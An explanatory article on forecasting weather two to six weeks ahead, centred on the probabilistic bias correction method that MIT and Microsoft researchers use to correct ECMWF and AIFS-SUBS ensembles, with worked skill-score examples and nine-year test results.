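# Correcting or replacing physics-based weather models: the MIT–Microsoft forecasts beyond two weeks and fully learned alternatives

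## Why are forecasts beyond two weeks so hard, and how can machine learning help?

A subseasonal forecast covers the weather two to six weeks ahead, usually as an average or total for a whole week. It falls between the ordinary weather forecast, which is useful out to about two weeks, and the seasonal outlook, which gives the odds for the coming months. Farmers, water managers, energy suppliers and emergency services make many decisions weeks ahead, but forecasts for this range have long been weak. In October 2026 a group of 13 researchers published a paper in *Nature* on probabilistic bias correction (PBC), a machine-learning method that improves them. PBC learns an existing forecast model's recurring errors from its past forecasts and reduces them in new ones.

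Winn (2026) announced the paper for the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) on 14 October in *Researchers improve weather forecasts looking two to six weeks out*. Judah Cohen, a research scientist, is the only author listed at MIT. The two lead authors are Hannah Guan, an undergraduate at Harvard College, and Soukayna Mouatadid of the University of Toronto. Guan, Mouatadid and colleagues (2026) had already described the method, probabilistic bias correction (PBC), in an April preprint titled *Enhancing AI and Dynamical Subseasonal Forecasts with Probabilistic Bias Correction*, which they later revised and retitled *Advancing Subseasonal Forecasting with Machine Learning*. Six of the 13 authors give a Microsoft affiliation in the preprint, though by October one of them, Jeremy Berman, was at the data company DTN. Jakob Schloer and Joshua Talib work at the European Centre for Medium-Range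 Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), the intergovernmental organisation whose physics-based model is the usual benchmark at this range. Schloer is also first author of the paper on ECMWF's own learned subseasonal model, which competes with PBC, and Talib co-wrote a paper introducing the AI Weather Quest, the public forecasting competition in which the team entered PBC.

Winn's case for the work starts with the Texas winter storms of February 2021. At least 246 people died in the shortages of power, heat and water that followed. With more notice, energy officials could have trucked extra natural gas into the affected areas. Guan and colleagues point to Kenya in 2018, where seasonal forecasts missed disastrous floods but subseasonal rainfall forecasts gave a clear warning in time to prepare.

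### Why skill falls after two weeks

Most weather forecasts still begin with a physics-based model, a program that divides the atmosphere and ocean into grid cells and steps the equations for wind, heat and moisture forward in time. Forecasters can only estimate the model's starting state, because observations are incomplete and imperfect. In papers published in 1963 and 1969, the MIT meteorologist Edward Lorenz showed that tiny differences in the starting state grow until two forecasts that began almost alike describe entirely different weather. *AIFS-SUBS* (Schloer, Tietsche and colleagues, 2026) estimates that information about the atmosphere's starting state decays within roughly two to three weeks.

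Cohen told Winn that Lorenz's limit "may have held people back" from trying to forecast beyond it. Cohen thinks the atmosphere could in theory produce endless patterns but keeps returning to a few, so that one pattern makes the next more likely. His view conflicts less with Lorenz's limit than it seems to, because the limit applies to the weather on a particular day, while subseasonal forecasters predict whether a whole week is likely to be warmer, wetter or stormier than usual. Schloer and colleagues score weekly averages because day-to-day variation is large compared with the part of the weather that anyone can still predict.

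Chaos would limit the forecast even if the model were perfect, and real models also have errors. A subseasonal forecast takes many time steps, each starting from the result of the last, and Guan and colleagues describe how small errors per step compound into large systematic ones over several weeks. These errors affect precipitation most because it depends on many parts of the model at once and varies sharply from place to place and from day to day.

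Some of these errors recur in every forecast. In *The WWRP/WCRP S2S Project and Its Achievements*, Vitart, Robertson and colleagues (2025) reviewed an international programme that ran from 2013 to 2023 and collected subseasonal forecasts from 13 centres. They report that the models tend to make the stratosphere too warm overall and the vortex of winds around the winter pole too cold and too strong. All the models produce too few blocking highs, the stationary high-pressure systems that divert storms, over the north-eastern Atlantic and Europe. A statistical method can learn an error from past forecasts if the error keeps the same sign in the same place and season.

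The third difficulty is that the influences that make seasonal outlooks possible are still weak at this range. Vitart and colleagues describe the ordinary forecast as an initial value problem, which depends on the atmosphere's starting state, and the seasonal outlook as a boundary condition problem, which depends on slower-changing surroundings such as the ocean. Warm or cold water in the tropical Pacific shifts the odds for a whole season. Dry soil can make heat and drought reinforce each other, and snow cover affects how much sunlight the ground absorbs. According to ECMWF's *AIFS-SUBS* (2026), a news item of 4 December, most of the information in the starting state has gone at two to six weeks, and the slow influence of ocean and land is not yet strong. Meteorologists call this range the "predictability desert".

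Two large-scale phenomena supply much of the remaining signal. The Madden–Julian Oscillation (MJO) is a broad area of enhanced tropical rainfall, with a drier area alongside it, that moves slowly eastward over the Indian and Pacific Oceans on a cycle of about 30 to 90 days. It alters winds and storm tracks far outside the tropics. Vitart and colleagues found that physics-based models can predict its course two to four weeks ahead, depending on the model, and that the average improved by three days between 2015 and 2023. The same models underestimate its effect on the North Pacific, the North Atlantic and Europe, so a forecast can predict the MJO correctly and still miss much of its effect on European weather.

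In a sudden stratospheric warming, the winter polar vortex high above the pole breaks down, and temperatures there can rise by tens of degrees within days. The disturbance may then spread downwards and affect surface weather for weeks. According to research reviewed by Vitart and colleagues, these warmings are predictable only one to two weeks ahead, but once one has happened, forecasts for weeks 3 to 6 can improve in certain regions.

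Forecast skill therefore varies over time, and a model may do well for a region in one season and badly in the next. Jadwiga Richter and Everette Joseph of the US National Center for Atmospheric Research, writing in Eos in October 2025, describe "windows of opportunity" in which models give strikingly accurate guidance three or four weeks ahead, but say nobody can yet reliably predict when a window will open. The variation also affects testing, so a method tested in a year with several strong MJO episodes can look better than it would in a quieter year.

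### From a model run to a probability

A single forecast beyond two weeks has little value, so forecasters run an ensemble of many forecasts, called members, for the same date, each with slightly different starting conditions or model settings. ECMWF ran its subseasonal ensemble with 51 members twice a week until June 2023 and has run it with 101 members every day since. The share of members that predict an unusually warm week is a first estimate of its probability. The spread between members also gives some indication of how much confidence to place in the forecast. For winter winds over the northern mid-latitudes in week 4, Vitart and colleagues report a correlation of 0.59 between the spread of ECMWF's ensemble and the size of its error.

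Forecasters define "unusually warm" relative to climatology, the historical distribution of weather for that place and time of year. Climatology can also serve as a forecast, since anyone can issue the historical odds without running a model, and it is hard to beat more than two weeks ahead.

Researchers check forecasts against a reanalysis, a gridded record of past weather that covers the whole globe, including places with few instruments. It is made by running one fixed version of a physics-based model and repeatedly fitting it to observations. Guan and colleagues use ERA5, ECMWF's reanalysis, from 1979 onwards as their ground truth.

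A hindcast is a forecast for a past date made with today's model, and a set of them shows how that model habitually differs from reality. ECMWF runs an 11-member hindcast for the same calendar date in each of the past 20 years. Suppose the model runs two degrees too cold over central Canada in week 4. Nearly every week-4 forecast there will look cold compared with past observations. ECMWF routinely corrects for this by comparing the forecast with the model's own hindcasts, which are also two degrees too cold, so a normal week looks normal. The text below uses "raw ECMWF" for the ensemble without this correction and "debiased ECMWF" for the ensemble with it.

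### What the skill scores mean

Guan and colleagues follow the rules of the AI Weather Quest. The targets are average temperature near the ground, total precipitation and average sea-level pressure, on a global grid with cells of 1.5 degrees, for week 3 (days 19–25) and week 4 (days 26–32). Only land cells count for temperature and precipitation. For each cell, the organisers use the weather around that date in the past 20 years to set four thresholds, which divide it into five equally likely bins, or quintiles. A forecast gives a probability for each bin. Climatology gives every bin 20%.

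The measure is the ranked probability skill score (RPSS). It starts from the ranked probability score (RPS) of one forecast for one place and week:

RPS = Σ (F(k) − O(k))², summed over k = 1 to 5

F(k) is the forecast probability that the week falls in bin k or lower. O(k) is 1 if it did and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. Because the probabilities are cumulative, a forecast that puts most of its weight one bin away from the outcome loses less than one that puts it four bins away. The skill score then compares the forecast with climatology over all places and weeks, giving each grid cell a weight in proportion to its area:

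RPSS = 1 − (total RPS of the forecast) ÷ (total RPS of climatology)

A perfect forecast scores 1, climatology scores 0, and anything worse than climatology is negative.

A forecast that leans towards warmth might give probabilities of 10, 15, 20, 25 and 30% from the coldest bin to the warmest. The cumulative values are then 0.10, 0.25, 0.45, 0.70 and 1. If these probabilities are exactly right, then over many such weeks 10% fall in the coldest bin and 30% in the warmest.

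| Bin in which the week falls | How often | RPS of the forecast | RPS of climatology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coldest | 10% | 1.765 | 1.200 |
| Second | 15% | 0.965 | 0.600 |
| Middle | 20% | 0.465 | 0.400 |
| Fourth | 25% | 0.365 | 0.600 |
| Warmest | 30% | 0.765 | 1.200 |
| Expected score | | 0.735 | 0.800 |

The skill is 1 − 0.735 ÷ 0.800, or about 0.08 on a scale that runs to 1. A score of 1 would require certainty about the right bin in every place every week, which chaos makes impossible. A forecast with a score as low as 0.08 can still be useful. Here the forecaster has correctly identified that the warmest bin is three times as likely as the coldest, which an energy company buying gas for the following month would want to know.

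The table also shows why these forecasts need long tests. Even a forecaster with the right probabilities would lose to climatology in 45% of individual comparisons, because climatology scores better whenever the week falls in one of the three coldest bins.

Small skill scores also change sharply with the size of the lean. With half the lean, at 15, 17.5, 20, 22.5 and 25%, a correct forecast has a skill of only 0.02, a quarter as much. Doubling the skill in an example like this one requires departing from 20% by about 1.4 times as much, and being right to do so. If the forecaster issues the original 10-to-30% lean when the true odds are even, the expected skill is −0.08. Unjustified confidence therefore lowers the score by about as much as justified confidence raises it, which is how even an ensemble that takes a lot of computing can score below climatology.

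Winn says that PBC "doubled forecasting accuracy" when applied to a gold-standard model. Guan and colleagues measured skill relative to climatology, and the gain differs by variable and input. For temperature and pressure, corrected ECMWF forecasts improve on debiased ECMWF by much less than a doubling. Winn also says that forecasts now beat climatology between two and six weeks for the first time, which is an overstatement at least for temperature. Vitart and colleagues scored 308 weekly forecasts from 2018 to 2023, using three bins instead of five, and found that several physics-based models beat climatology for temperature north of 30°N out to days 26–32. An average over the models beat climatology across most land areas up to week 4 for temperature and week 3 for precipitation, with most of the skill in the tropics by week 3.

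Guan and colleagues report worse results, with both physics-based and learned ensembles routinely scoring below climatology at these lead times, especially outside the tropics. Bias may explain part of the difference. In their own tests, debiasing raised ECMWF's temperature and pressure scores from below climatology to above it, but even debiased precipitation forecasts had skill close to zero.

### Two routes for machine learning

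One way to use machine learning is post-processing, in which the forecast model runs as usual and a learned method then corrects the result. The correction does not have to reproduce the physics of the atmosphere and needs only past forecasts, the weather that followed them and recent observations. It can also be trained directly on the quantity the user wants, such as quintile probabilities for week 4. However, it depends on the underlying forecast, which must contain some signal for the correction to bring out.

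*Subseasonal Climate Forecasting*, Microsoft's project page, describes the work that led the Microsoft side of the PBC team to this approach. For an earlier US government contest to forecast temperature and precipitation in the western United States, the team built two regression models. Averaging them with the debiased US physics-based model improved that model's skill by 40–50% for temperature and 129–169% for precipitation over 2011–2018. The team concluded that physics and learning had complementary strengths and moved on to adaptive bias correction, which adjusts a model's single best estimate. This method reduced the errors of eight operational physics-based models. PBC extends it to whole probability distributions.

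The other approach is to replace the physics-based forecast with a fully learned model, a neural network trained on decades of past weather data, usually ERA5, to predict the global atmosphere a few hours or a day ahead. Forecasters then feed each prediction back in as the next starting point until they reach week 6. ECMWF now runs one such model, AIFS-SUBS, experimentally in real time. A fully learned model does not necessarily have the same systematic errors as a physics-based one, but it can develop its own, because it also takes many steps, over which errors can accumulate.

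Schloer and colleagues identify a further difficulty in training. A global learned model is normally trained to predict only the next step or the next few, because training through a long chain of steps takes a lot of computation and is numerically unstable. The weak signals that matter in weeks 3 to 6 barely show up over such short periods. These signals also come largely from events like sudden stratospheric warmings and MJO episodes, which happen only a few times a year, so the few decades of good records contain few examples to learn from.

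Post-processing had better results at first. In a 2022 competition that the international programme organised with ECMWF and the Swiss Data Science Center, all three winners corrected physics-based forecasts and beat a calibrated version of ECMWF's own forecasts, while entries that tried to replace the physics-based model did less well. Vitart and colleagues noted that fully learned models had improved a good deal since then and called for a new competition between the two approaches. The AI Weather Quest has since made that comparison possible.

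Forecasters can combine the two approaches. PBC can correct the output of any forecast model, and Guan and colleagues applied it to both the learned model AIFS-SUBS and ECMWF's physics-based ensemble. Comparing a corrected physics-based forecast with an uncorrected learned one therefore doesn't show how much of the difference comes from the underlying model and how much from the correction.

The term "end-to-end" has two senses in learned forecasting. In the narrower sense, a neural network performs the whole forecast, from an estimated starting state to the weather weeks later. AIFS-SUBS is end-to-end in this sense only. It starts from an analysis, a gridded best estimate of current conditions that ECMWF makes by fitting its physics-based model to observations. Its training data, ERA5, comes from an older version of the same model. In the wider sense, a network learns the entire path from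 raw satellite, balloon and station readings to the forecast, so it can run each day without the physics-based system.

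## How does probabilistic bias correction work?

Forecasting centres already use hindcasts to correct recurring errors in their models, and PBC learns from the same hindcasts. ECMWF's *SEAS5 user guide* (2017), which covers the centre's seasonal forecasts, explains that a model's bias varies with season, region and lead time (the number of days between the start of a forecast and the weather it describes). A single adjustment would therefore not be enough, and centres need hindcasts for every time of year. The bias can be as large as the year-to-year variation in a season's average weather.

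### The routine correction

ECMWF starts a new set of 11-member, 20-year hindcasts on every odd-numbered day of the month. According to *Creation of SUBS-M-Climate*, a page of ECMWF's guide for forecasters, the centre pools the hindcasts from five neighbouring start dates. This gives 1,100 values for each place, time of year and lead time, which together form the "model climate", the range of weather the model tends to produce.

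The correction takes its thresholds from this model climate instead of the observed one. In the earlier example of a model that runs two degrees too cold over central Canada, suppose that the coldest fifth of January weeks average below −20 °C. The coldest fifth of the model's hindcast weeks then average below −22 °C. A member that predicts −21 °C falls in the coldest bin under the observed threshold, but in the second-coldest under the model's own. In symbols, with F(k) again the probability of bin k or lower:

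Raw forecast: F(k) = share of members below the observed threshold k

Debiased forecast: F(k) = share of members below threshold k of the model climate

ECMWF presents its own products in the same way. *Getting the most out of ECMWF sub-seasonal forecasts* (Hewson, 2025) describes charts that plot forecast quantiles against hindcast quantiles. Upgrades in 2023 and 2024 roughly doubled the frequency of the hindcasts, so they now define the model climate more precisely. Guan and colleagues pooled 1,980 hindcast values from nine start dates to reproduce the routine correction as a baseline for PBC.

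Besides subtracting two degrees, this method corrects for model weather that varies too little from year to year, because the thresholds of the model climate then lie closer together. However, it never compares an individual hindcast with the weather that followed. A model's hindcasts could contain the right number of cold weeks, but in the wrong years. Its model climate would then match the observed climate exactly, so the routine correction would leave its forecasts unchanged, even though they would be worthless. Detecting this kind of error requires pairs of past forecasts and outcomes, which PBC uses.

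### From the Rodeo to adaptive bias correction

The Subseasonal Climate Forecast Rodeo, a US contest, led the team towards post-processing. The US Bureau of Reclamation, which manages water in the western states, and the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration ran it in real time for a year. Microsoft's *Improving Subseasonal Forecasting with Machine Learning* describes the two regression models in the team's entry. One started from a large collection of weather measurements and physics-based forecasts and discarded the irrelevant ones. The other used only past values of the temperature or precipitation it had to predict, including those from similar periods. Each model alone beat the debiased version of CFSv2, the US physics-based model.

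Mouatadid, Orenstein and colleagues then turned to simpler methods. *Learned Benchmarks for Subseasonal Forecasting* introduced several small models with names ending in "++", each an adaptive version of a standard baseline. Climatology++, for example, forecasts a historical average but adjusts the range of past dates it includes. For precipitation, it was 9% more accurate than the US operational model, without using any physics-based forecast.

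Adaptive bias correction (ABC), published in *Nature Communications* in 2023, combines three of these models. Mouatadid, Orenstein and colleagues (2022) gave the three equal weight in *Adaptive Bias Correction for Improved Subseasonal Forecasting*. Dynamical++ takes a physics-based model's average forecast, subtracts the model's usual value for that time of year and adds the usual observed value. Climatology++ does not use the physics-based model. Persistence++ uses a regression for each place to combine the forecast with climatology and recent weather.

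They tested ABC on two-week averages at 376 grid points across the contiguous United States from 2018 to 2021. ABC raised ECMWF's skill by 60–90% for temperature, from baselines of 0.18–0.25, and by 40–69% for precipitation, from baselines of 0.11–0.15. According to a caption on Microsoft's page, ABC doubled or tripled the skill of both CFSv2 and ECMWF, but the paper reports gains that large only for CFSv2. After correction, even one of the weaker physics-based models forecast precipitation about as well as the best uncorrected one.

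These percentages are not comparable with those for PBC, because the Rodeo used a different score, the uncentred anomaly correlation. An anomaly is the difference between a value and its long-term average. Writing f for the list of forecast anomalies at all the grid points and y for the observed ones, the score is

skill = (f · y) ÷ (‖f‖ ‖y‖)

The numerator multiplies the two anomalies at each point and adds up the products. The denominator divides by the overall size of each list, so the score always lies between −1 and 1. Tripling every predicted anomaly would not change the score. It therefore measures how well the forecast matches the pattern of warm and cold but, unlike the ranked probability score, does not penalise overconfidence.

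ABC reduced CFSv2's average cold bias from 1.2 to 0.18 °C, but it left most of ECMWF's dry bias over the south-eastern United States, which fell from an average of 8.12 mm to 6.24 mm. Mouatadid and colleagues suggest that the remaining errors may reflect recent shifts in regional weather, which a correction learned from earlier years would miss.

They also looked for conditions in which ABC was most likely to help, such as particular phases of the MJO. Average skill for precipitation in weeks 3–4 was highest when they used ABC for about 81% of forecasts and debiased ECMWF for the rest. They used the same four years to identify these conditions and to measure the gain, so the gain may be smaller in other years. PBC does not include this selection step.

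For probabilistic forecasting, ABC's main limitation is that it corrects a single best estimate. A forecaster can get probabilities from it by applying the learned corrections to each ensemble member and counting how many fall in each bin. Mouatadid and colleagues found that this beat ECMWF on two probability scores, but they had tuned the corrections to bring one number closer to the outcome. They wrote that a method would ideally optimise a probability score directly, as PBC does.

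### Turning the ensemble into probabilities

PBC first reduces an ensemble to four numbers for each grid cell, the shares of members that fall below each of the four thresholds between quintiles. If 35 of 101 members fall below the lowest threshold, the first share, F(1), is about 0.35. The fifth cumulative probability is always 1. Guan and colleagues set the thresholds from 100 observed values, taken in each of the past 20 years on the target date and two and four days before and after it.

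PBC also converts the observed weather into four numbers, the values of O(k) in the RPS formula. A week that fell in the second bin becomes 0, 1, 1, 1. For each past forecast, PBC now has four probabilities and the four observed values to compare them with. It does not use the individual members after this step.

PBC corrects each threshold separately, so it can change a forecast in more ways than a shift in degrees or millimetres can. If the members of an ensemble are usually too close together around a normal value, the forecast gives too little probability to the extremes, so F(1) is too low and F(4) is too high. PBC can raise F(1) and lower F(4), which widens the distribution without moving its centre.

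Two methods, Debias++ and Persistence++, then correct the probabilities independently.

### Debias++

Debias++ measures how far the model's probabilities have differed from observed frequencies in the past and removes the difference. Take a grid cell where the model predicts too many dry weeks. Over the past 20 years, at this time of year, it has given the driest bin a probability of 28% on average, but only 20% of weeks have fallen there. Today's forecast gives 35%. Debias++ subtracts the gap of eight percentage points and issues 27%. At the other thresholds it subtracts whatever gap it finds there. With illustrative values:

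| Probability of falling in | Model's past average | Observed frequency | Today's forecast | After Debias++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driest bin | 28% | 20% | 35% | 27% |
| Driest two bins | 49% | 40% | 58% | 49% |
| Driest three bins | 68% | 60% | 76% | 68% |
| Driest four bins | 85% | 80% | 90% | 85% |

The raw forecast gives the five bins probabilities of 35, 23, 18, 14 and 10%, from driest to wettest. The corrected forecast gives them 27, 22, 19, 17 and 15%, which still leans dry, but much less. The raw forecast's probability for the driest bin is 15 points above the climatological 20%. Eight of those points also appear in an average year, and the other seven are specific to this week's forecast.

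The formula is short:

corrected F(k) = F(k) + average of [O(k) − F(k)] over the training weeks

Subtracting the average gap is the best fixed adjustment that anyone could make for this score. The RPS is a sum of squared errors, and the constant that most reduces an average squared error is the average error itself. Removing it lowers the mean squared error by the square of the gap. In the example, the four gaps together lower the RPS over the training weeks by

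0.08² + 0.09² + 0.08² + 0.05² ≈ 0.023

Climatology has an RPS of 0.80 over the same weeks, so the skill score rises by about 0.03. That is a large gain at a range where a forecast with a skill of 0.08 can be useful, and the correction takes only four subtractions. The gain in new forecasts will usually be a little smaller, because the gap over the past 20 years is only an estimate of the current gap.

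Debias++ corrects towards the observed frequency of the lowest bin, which can differ from 20%. Each year's thresholds come from the previous 20 years, so where the climate has warmed, fewer than a fifth of weeks have fallen in the coldest bin.

Debias++ chooses among three definitions of "at this time of year". The training weeks can start up to 14, 28 or 35 days either side of the target date, in each of the past 20 years. The model's bias may differ between early and late spring, which favours a narrow window, but a narrow window contains less data. The 14-day option covers 29 days a year, or roughly 80 separate weeks over 20 years. If those weeks were independent, the observed frequency of a one-in-five event would have a standard error of about 4.5 percentage points, more than half the eight-point gap in the example. The 35-day option has roughly 200 separate weeks, which would reduce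 the standard error to about 2.8 points.

Debias++ handles this trade-off separately for each target date, using the window that would have given the best average RPS over the preceding three years. This choice is the "adaptive" part of the method and comes from an older method, Dynamical++. Dynamical++ also chose how many successive forecasts to average, issued on up to 42 dates, but in PBC, Debias++ uses only the latest forecast.

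A fixed shift in probability can overcorrect when the forecast is unusual. If the model in the example gave the driest bin only 5%, subtracting eight points would leave −3%. The shift is right on average over many weeks, but the model can't overstate the chance of a dry week by eight points when only 5% of its members are dry. Debias++ sets negative results to 0 and results above 100% to 100%, but a probability of zero is still too confident for a forecast three or four weeks ahead.

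Debias++ also does not adjust the strength of the model's signal. If today's probability is seven points above the model's usual value, the corrected probability is seven points above the observed frequency, whether or not such differences have predicted outcomes in the past. Persistence++ addresses this limitation.

### Persistence++

Persistence++ is a linear regression, fitted separately for each grid cell and each threshold. Its formula is

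corrected F(k) = b₀ + b₁C(k) + b₂R(k) + b₃E(k) + b₄F(k)

C(k) is a climatology, the share of the past 20 years in which the week starting on the same calendar date fell below the threshold. R(k) is 1 if a recent week fell below the threshold and 0 otherwise, and E(k) is the same for an earlier week. F(k) is the model's forecast. The regression finds the five weights, b₀ to b₄, that minimize the formula's squared error on the training data. It uses the whole training record instead of a window around the date and accounts for the time of year through the climatology.

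The more recent of the two observed weeks is the last full week before the forecast is issued, and the gap between them depends on the lead time. For a week-4 forecast issued on 20 November, which covers 15–21 December, the observed weeks are 13–19 November and 19–25 October. These observations allow the correction to respond to conditions that tend to last, such as a long dry spell.

Suppose that for the driest bin in the example the weights are −0.02 for the constant, 0.3 for climatology, 0.06 for the recent week, 0.04 for the earlier week and 0.5 for the forecast. Climatology is 20%, the forecast is 35%, and neither observed week was in the driest bin. The result is

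−0.02 + 0.3 × 0.20 + 0.06 × 0 + 0.04 × 0 + 0.5 × 0.35 = 0.215

or 21.5%. Today's forecast is seven points above the model's usual 28%, and the weight of 0.5 keeps half of that difference, 3.5 points. The absence of recent dry weeks takes off another two. If the most recent week had been in the driest bin, the result would have been 27.5%.

The weight on the forecast reflects how well its departures from normal have predicted the weather in that place. If the model has had no skill there, the weight should be close to zero, and the corrected forecast stays near climatology. A regression can also give a forecast a negative weight if cold weeks have tended to follow forecasts of warmth, although in a short record that pattern would often be due to chance.

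Raw forecasts and climatology are both special cases of the formula. Setting b₄ to 1 and the other weights to 0 gives the raw forecast. For the lowest threshold, setting b₀ to 0.2 and the other weights to 0 gives the climatological forecast. Since least squares finds the best weights for the training data, Persistence++ cannot have a larger squared error than either one on those data, though it may on new weeks. As with Debias++, the result can fall outside the range from 0 to 100%, in which case PBC moves it to the nearest limit.

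Ensemble size matters more for Persistence++ than for Debias++. Much of its training record consists of hindcasts with only 11 members. For an event with a true probability of 20%, their sampling error is about 12 percentage points, compared with about four for a current 101-member forecast. This noise has little effect on the average gap that Debias++ calculates, because it cancels over many weeks. In the regression that Persistence++ uses, however, it shrinks the weight on the forecast towards zero, so the method probably gives a 101-member ensemble somewhat less weight than it should.

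For ECMWF's temperature and pressure forecasts, Guan and colleagues give the Persistence++ regression debiased probabilities instead of raw ones. They compute these by comparing the ensemble with the model's own thresholds, as in the routine correction. They use observed thresholds for ECMWF's precipitation forecasts, as in the example, and for PoET, a neural network that corrects ECMWF's ensemble before PBC receives it. Debias++ always uses observed thresholds.

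### Making the probabilities consistent

Both methods correct each threshold separately, so the results can contradict each other. Suppose a correction gives 32% for the lowest bin and 28% for the lowest two bins together. The second bin would then have a probability of −4%.

PBC repairs this with isotonic regression, a standard procedure that finds the never-decreasing sequence closest to the original in squared distance. Here it replaces both values with their average, 30%, which leaves the second bin with a probability of zero. If the sequence is already in order, nothing changes.

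This step improves the score whatever the weather turns out to be. The two thresholds contribute the following amounts to the RPS:

| Where the week falls | With 32% and 28% | With 30% and 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest bin | 0.9808 | 0.9800 |
| Second bin | 0.6208 | 0.5800 |
| Any higher bin | 0.1808 | 0.1800 |

The repair always improves the score of an out-of-order sequence because the outcome is itself a sequence that never decreases. It is 0 in every bin below the one where the week falls and 1 from that bin on. The set of all sequences that never decrease is convex, which means that any weighted average of two of them is also in the set. Moving a point from outside a convex set to the nearest point in it brings the point closer to every member of the set. The RPS is the squared distance between the forecast and the outcome, so the repair lowers it whichever outcome occurs.

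Raising negative probabilities to 0 and lowering those above 100% to 100% can never worsen the score, because every outcome counts as either 0 or 100%. The corrections that Debias++ and Persistence++ learn can worsen it, and they help only if past errors recur.

PBC applies the repair to Debias++ and Persistence++ separately, then averages their probabilities with equal weight. In the example, 27% and 21.5% average to about 24%. The averaged sequence is in order because both repaired sequences are.

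Averaging also has a mathematical advantage under a squared score. For any outcome,

RPS of the average = average of the two RPSs − ¼ × squared distance between the two forecasts

The combined forecast can still score worse than the better of its two parts in a given week, but never worse than the average of their scores. It gains most when the two disagree. They should often disagree, because Debias++ keeps the model's full signal and adjusts for the season, while Persistence++ can weaken the signal and takes recent weather into account.

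### Retraining every day

Guan and colleagues retrain PBC each day with the newest observations and forecasts, using only data that would have been available on the day the forecast was issued. For a forecast issued on 20 November for mid-December, they can train PBC on data from the week that ended on 19 November but nothing later, even if they run the test years afterwards.

Without this rule, a test on past years could easily overstate the method's accuracy. A correction trained on all the years from 2016 to 2024 would contain information about the weeks on which the researchers scored it. Thresholds and climatologies could leak information in the same way, so they also come only from earlier years. The rule does not cover decisions that people made once for the whole method, such as which three windows to offer or which thresholds to use for precipitation. A forecast submitted before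 the weather happens is a stricter test of those decisions.

Retraining also helps when the underlying model changes. ECMWF upgrades its model regularly, and an upgrade can remove one bias and introduce another. A centre that runs hindcasts with the new version can retrain PBC on 20 years of that version's errors, without waiting for years of live forecasts. The same applies to fully learned models such as AIFS-SUBS, for which Guan and colleagues generated 10-member hindcasts for the matching date in each of the previous 20 years.

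Persistence++ uses observations from the past few weeks, so part of the correction responds to current weather even if the weights barely change from day to day.

### Small linear corrections, not deep networks

PBC, which Winn describes as a machine-learning model, contains no neural network, and its correction for one grid cell is simple enough to calculate in a spreadsheet. Debias++ subtracts averages, Persistence++ fits five weights by ordinary least squares, and the remaining steps limit, reorder and average the results.

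A global grid with cells of 1.5 degrees has about 29,000 cells, so Persistence++ needs around 580,000 weights to correct the pressure forecast at one lead time. It fits these weights in independent groups of five, whereas PoET has about 27 million parameters in a single network. Mengist and Seo (2026) also use a deep network to correct temperature and precipitation forecasts beyond two weeks. Their network is a U-Net, which condenses a map into broad features and then expands it again, so the correction in one place can depend on conditions far away.

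PBC corrects each cell using only that cell's forecast and past weather, so it cannot use such patterns. If the model consistently places a rain band one cell too far north, PBC can raise the usual probability of rain in the southern cell and lower it in the northern one, but it cannot use today's forecast for the northern cell to predict rain in the southern one. It also doesn't take the phase of the MJO as an input.

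The team's earlier comparisons are the best evidence that simple corrections can be enough. Mouatadid and colleagues tested ABC against a neural network with one hidden layer of 200 units, which corrected temperature and precipitation together for the whole United States. ABC had higher skill for both variables and both forecast periods. It also beat two conventional statistical methods, and for ECMWF precipitation it had twice the skill of the best of the three alternatives. Microsoft reports that ABC or one of its components also came first in every task when compared with seven machine-learning and deep-learning methods.

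The same team developed ABC and ran these comparisons, which covered only the United States and single-value forecasts. A larger network trained on global data might still find errors that depend on the wider weather pattern. But the short record favours small models. Even with a window of 71 days a year, 20 years contain only about 200 separate weeks from which to estimate a seasonal bias in one place. That is enough to estimate an average or a handful of weights, but a network with millions of parameters has to pool data from many places and lead times to avoid fitting noise.

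## How much does the correction improve a physics-based forecast?

The main test of PBC used ECMWF's physics-based ensemble, which forecasters widely regard as the best at this range. Guan and colleagues corrected its forecasts from 2016 to 2024 and compared the results with both raw and debiased ECMWF. The comparison with debiased ECMWF matters more, because forecasting centres already debias their forecasts routinely. PBC improved on debiased ECMWF by roughly a third for temperature and a quarter for pressure. For precipitation, debiased ECMWF did about as well as climatology, and PBC did better.

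### The nine-year test

For most of this period, ECMWF ran its subseasonal ensemble on Mondays and Thursdays. Weeks 3 and 4 of a Thursday forecast begin on a Monday, and those of a Monday forecast begin on a Friday. Guan and colleagues scored every week that began on a Monday or Friday, except one that began on a leap day, which gave them 939 target dates. They used ERA5 as the truth, so a good precipitation score means that a forecast matched ERA5, which can differ from rain gauge records. A user could train PBC on another record instead.

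The 939 dates provide less evidence than 939 independent tests would. A week that begins on a Friday shares three days with the scored week before it and four with the one after, so the nine years contain only about 470 separate weeks. Even separate weeks may not be independent, because unusual weather can last for a month or more. To estimate how much the scores vary, the April version of the paper used an ordinary bootstrap, which redraws individual test dates many times. The revised version redraws runs of consecutive dates, so one long warm spell no longer counts as several independent successes.

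| Variable | RPSS of debiased ECMWF | Change with PBC | Grid cells that improved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature | 0.07–0.10 | +26–37% | 91–92% |
| Sea-level pressure | 0.06–0.11 | +16–32% | 89–91% |
| Precipitation | Close to 0 | Becomes positive | 98% |

The ranges cover the two lead times. The April version put the upper end of both percentage gains one point higher.

The correction raises the temperature and pressure scores by between 0.01 and 0.04, on a scale where 1 is a perfect forecast. If a score of 0.10 rises by 26%, to 0.126, the forecast's total error falls from 90% of climatology's to 87.4%, a reduction of about 3%. That is a real gain for a forecast this far ahead, but smaller than "26%" may suggest.

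The share of improved cells measures how widespread the gain is but not how large, because a cell counts as improved if its score over the nine years rises at all. Neighbouring cells also share much of their weather, so their improvements are not fully independent evidence. For temperature and pressure, about one cell in ten did not improve.

PBC beat both raw and debiased ECMWF in every season. It also scored higher across the world's regions, although some of these improvements were statistically significant over only one of the two baselines. Guan and colleagues mapped the remaining bias in each of the five bins. PBC reduced temperature and precipitation bias more than routine debiasing did. For pressure, they report a substantial reduction from raw ECMWF but do not claim an improvement over debiased ECMWF.

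The temperature and pressure gains over raw ECMWF are much larger, but the routine correction already delivers much of them.

### Why the routine correction hurt precipitation forecasts

For precipitation, raw ECMWF forecasts had a low but positive score. Debiasing, the routine correction, lowered it to almost zero. PBC tripled the raw score, according to the April version.

One possible reason is that the model's thresholds draw on a wider range of dates than the observed thresholds. The debiased baseline pools hindcasts from nine start dates, which span about four weeks when there are two start dates a week, as in most of the test period. The observed thresholds come from dates at most eight days apart. Where a rainy season begins abruptly, four weeks can include both dry and wet conditions, so the model's thresholds may fit the target week poorly. ECMWF's current procedure uses five start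 dates within nine days, which should reduce this problem.

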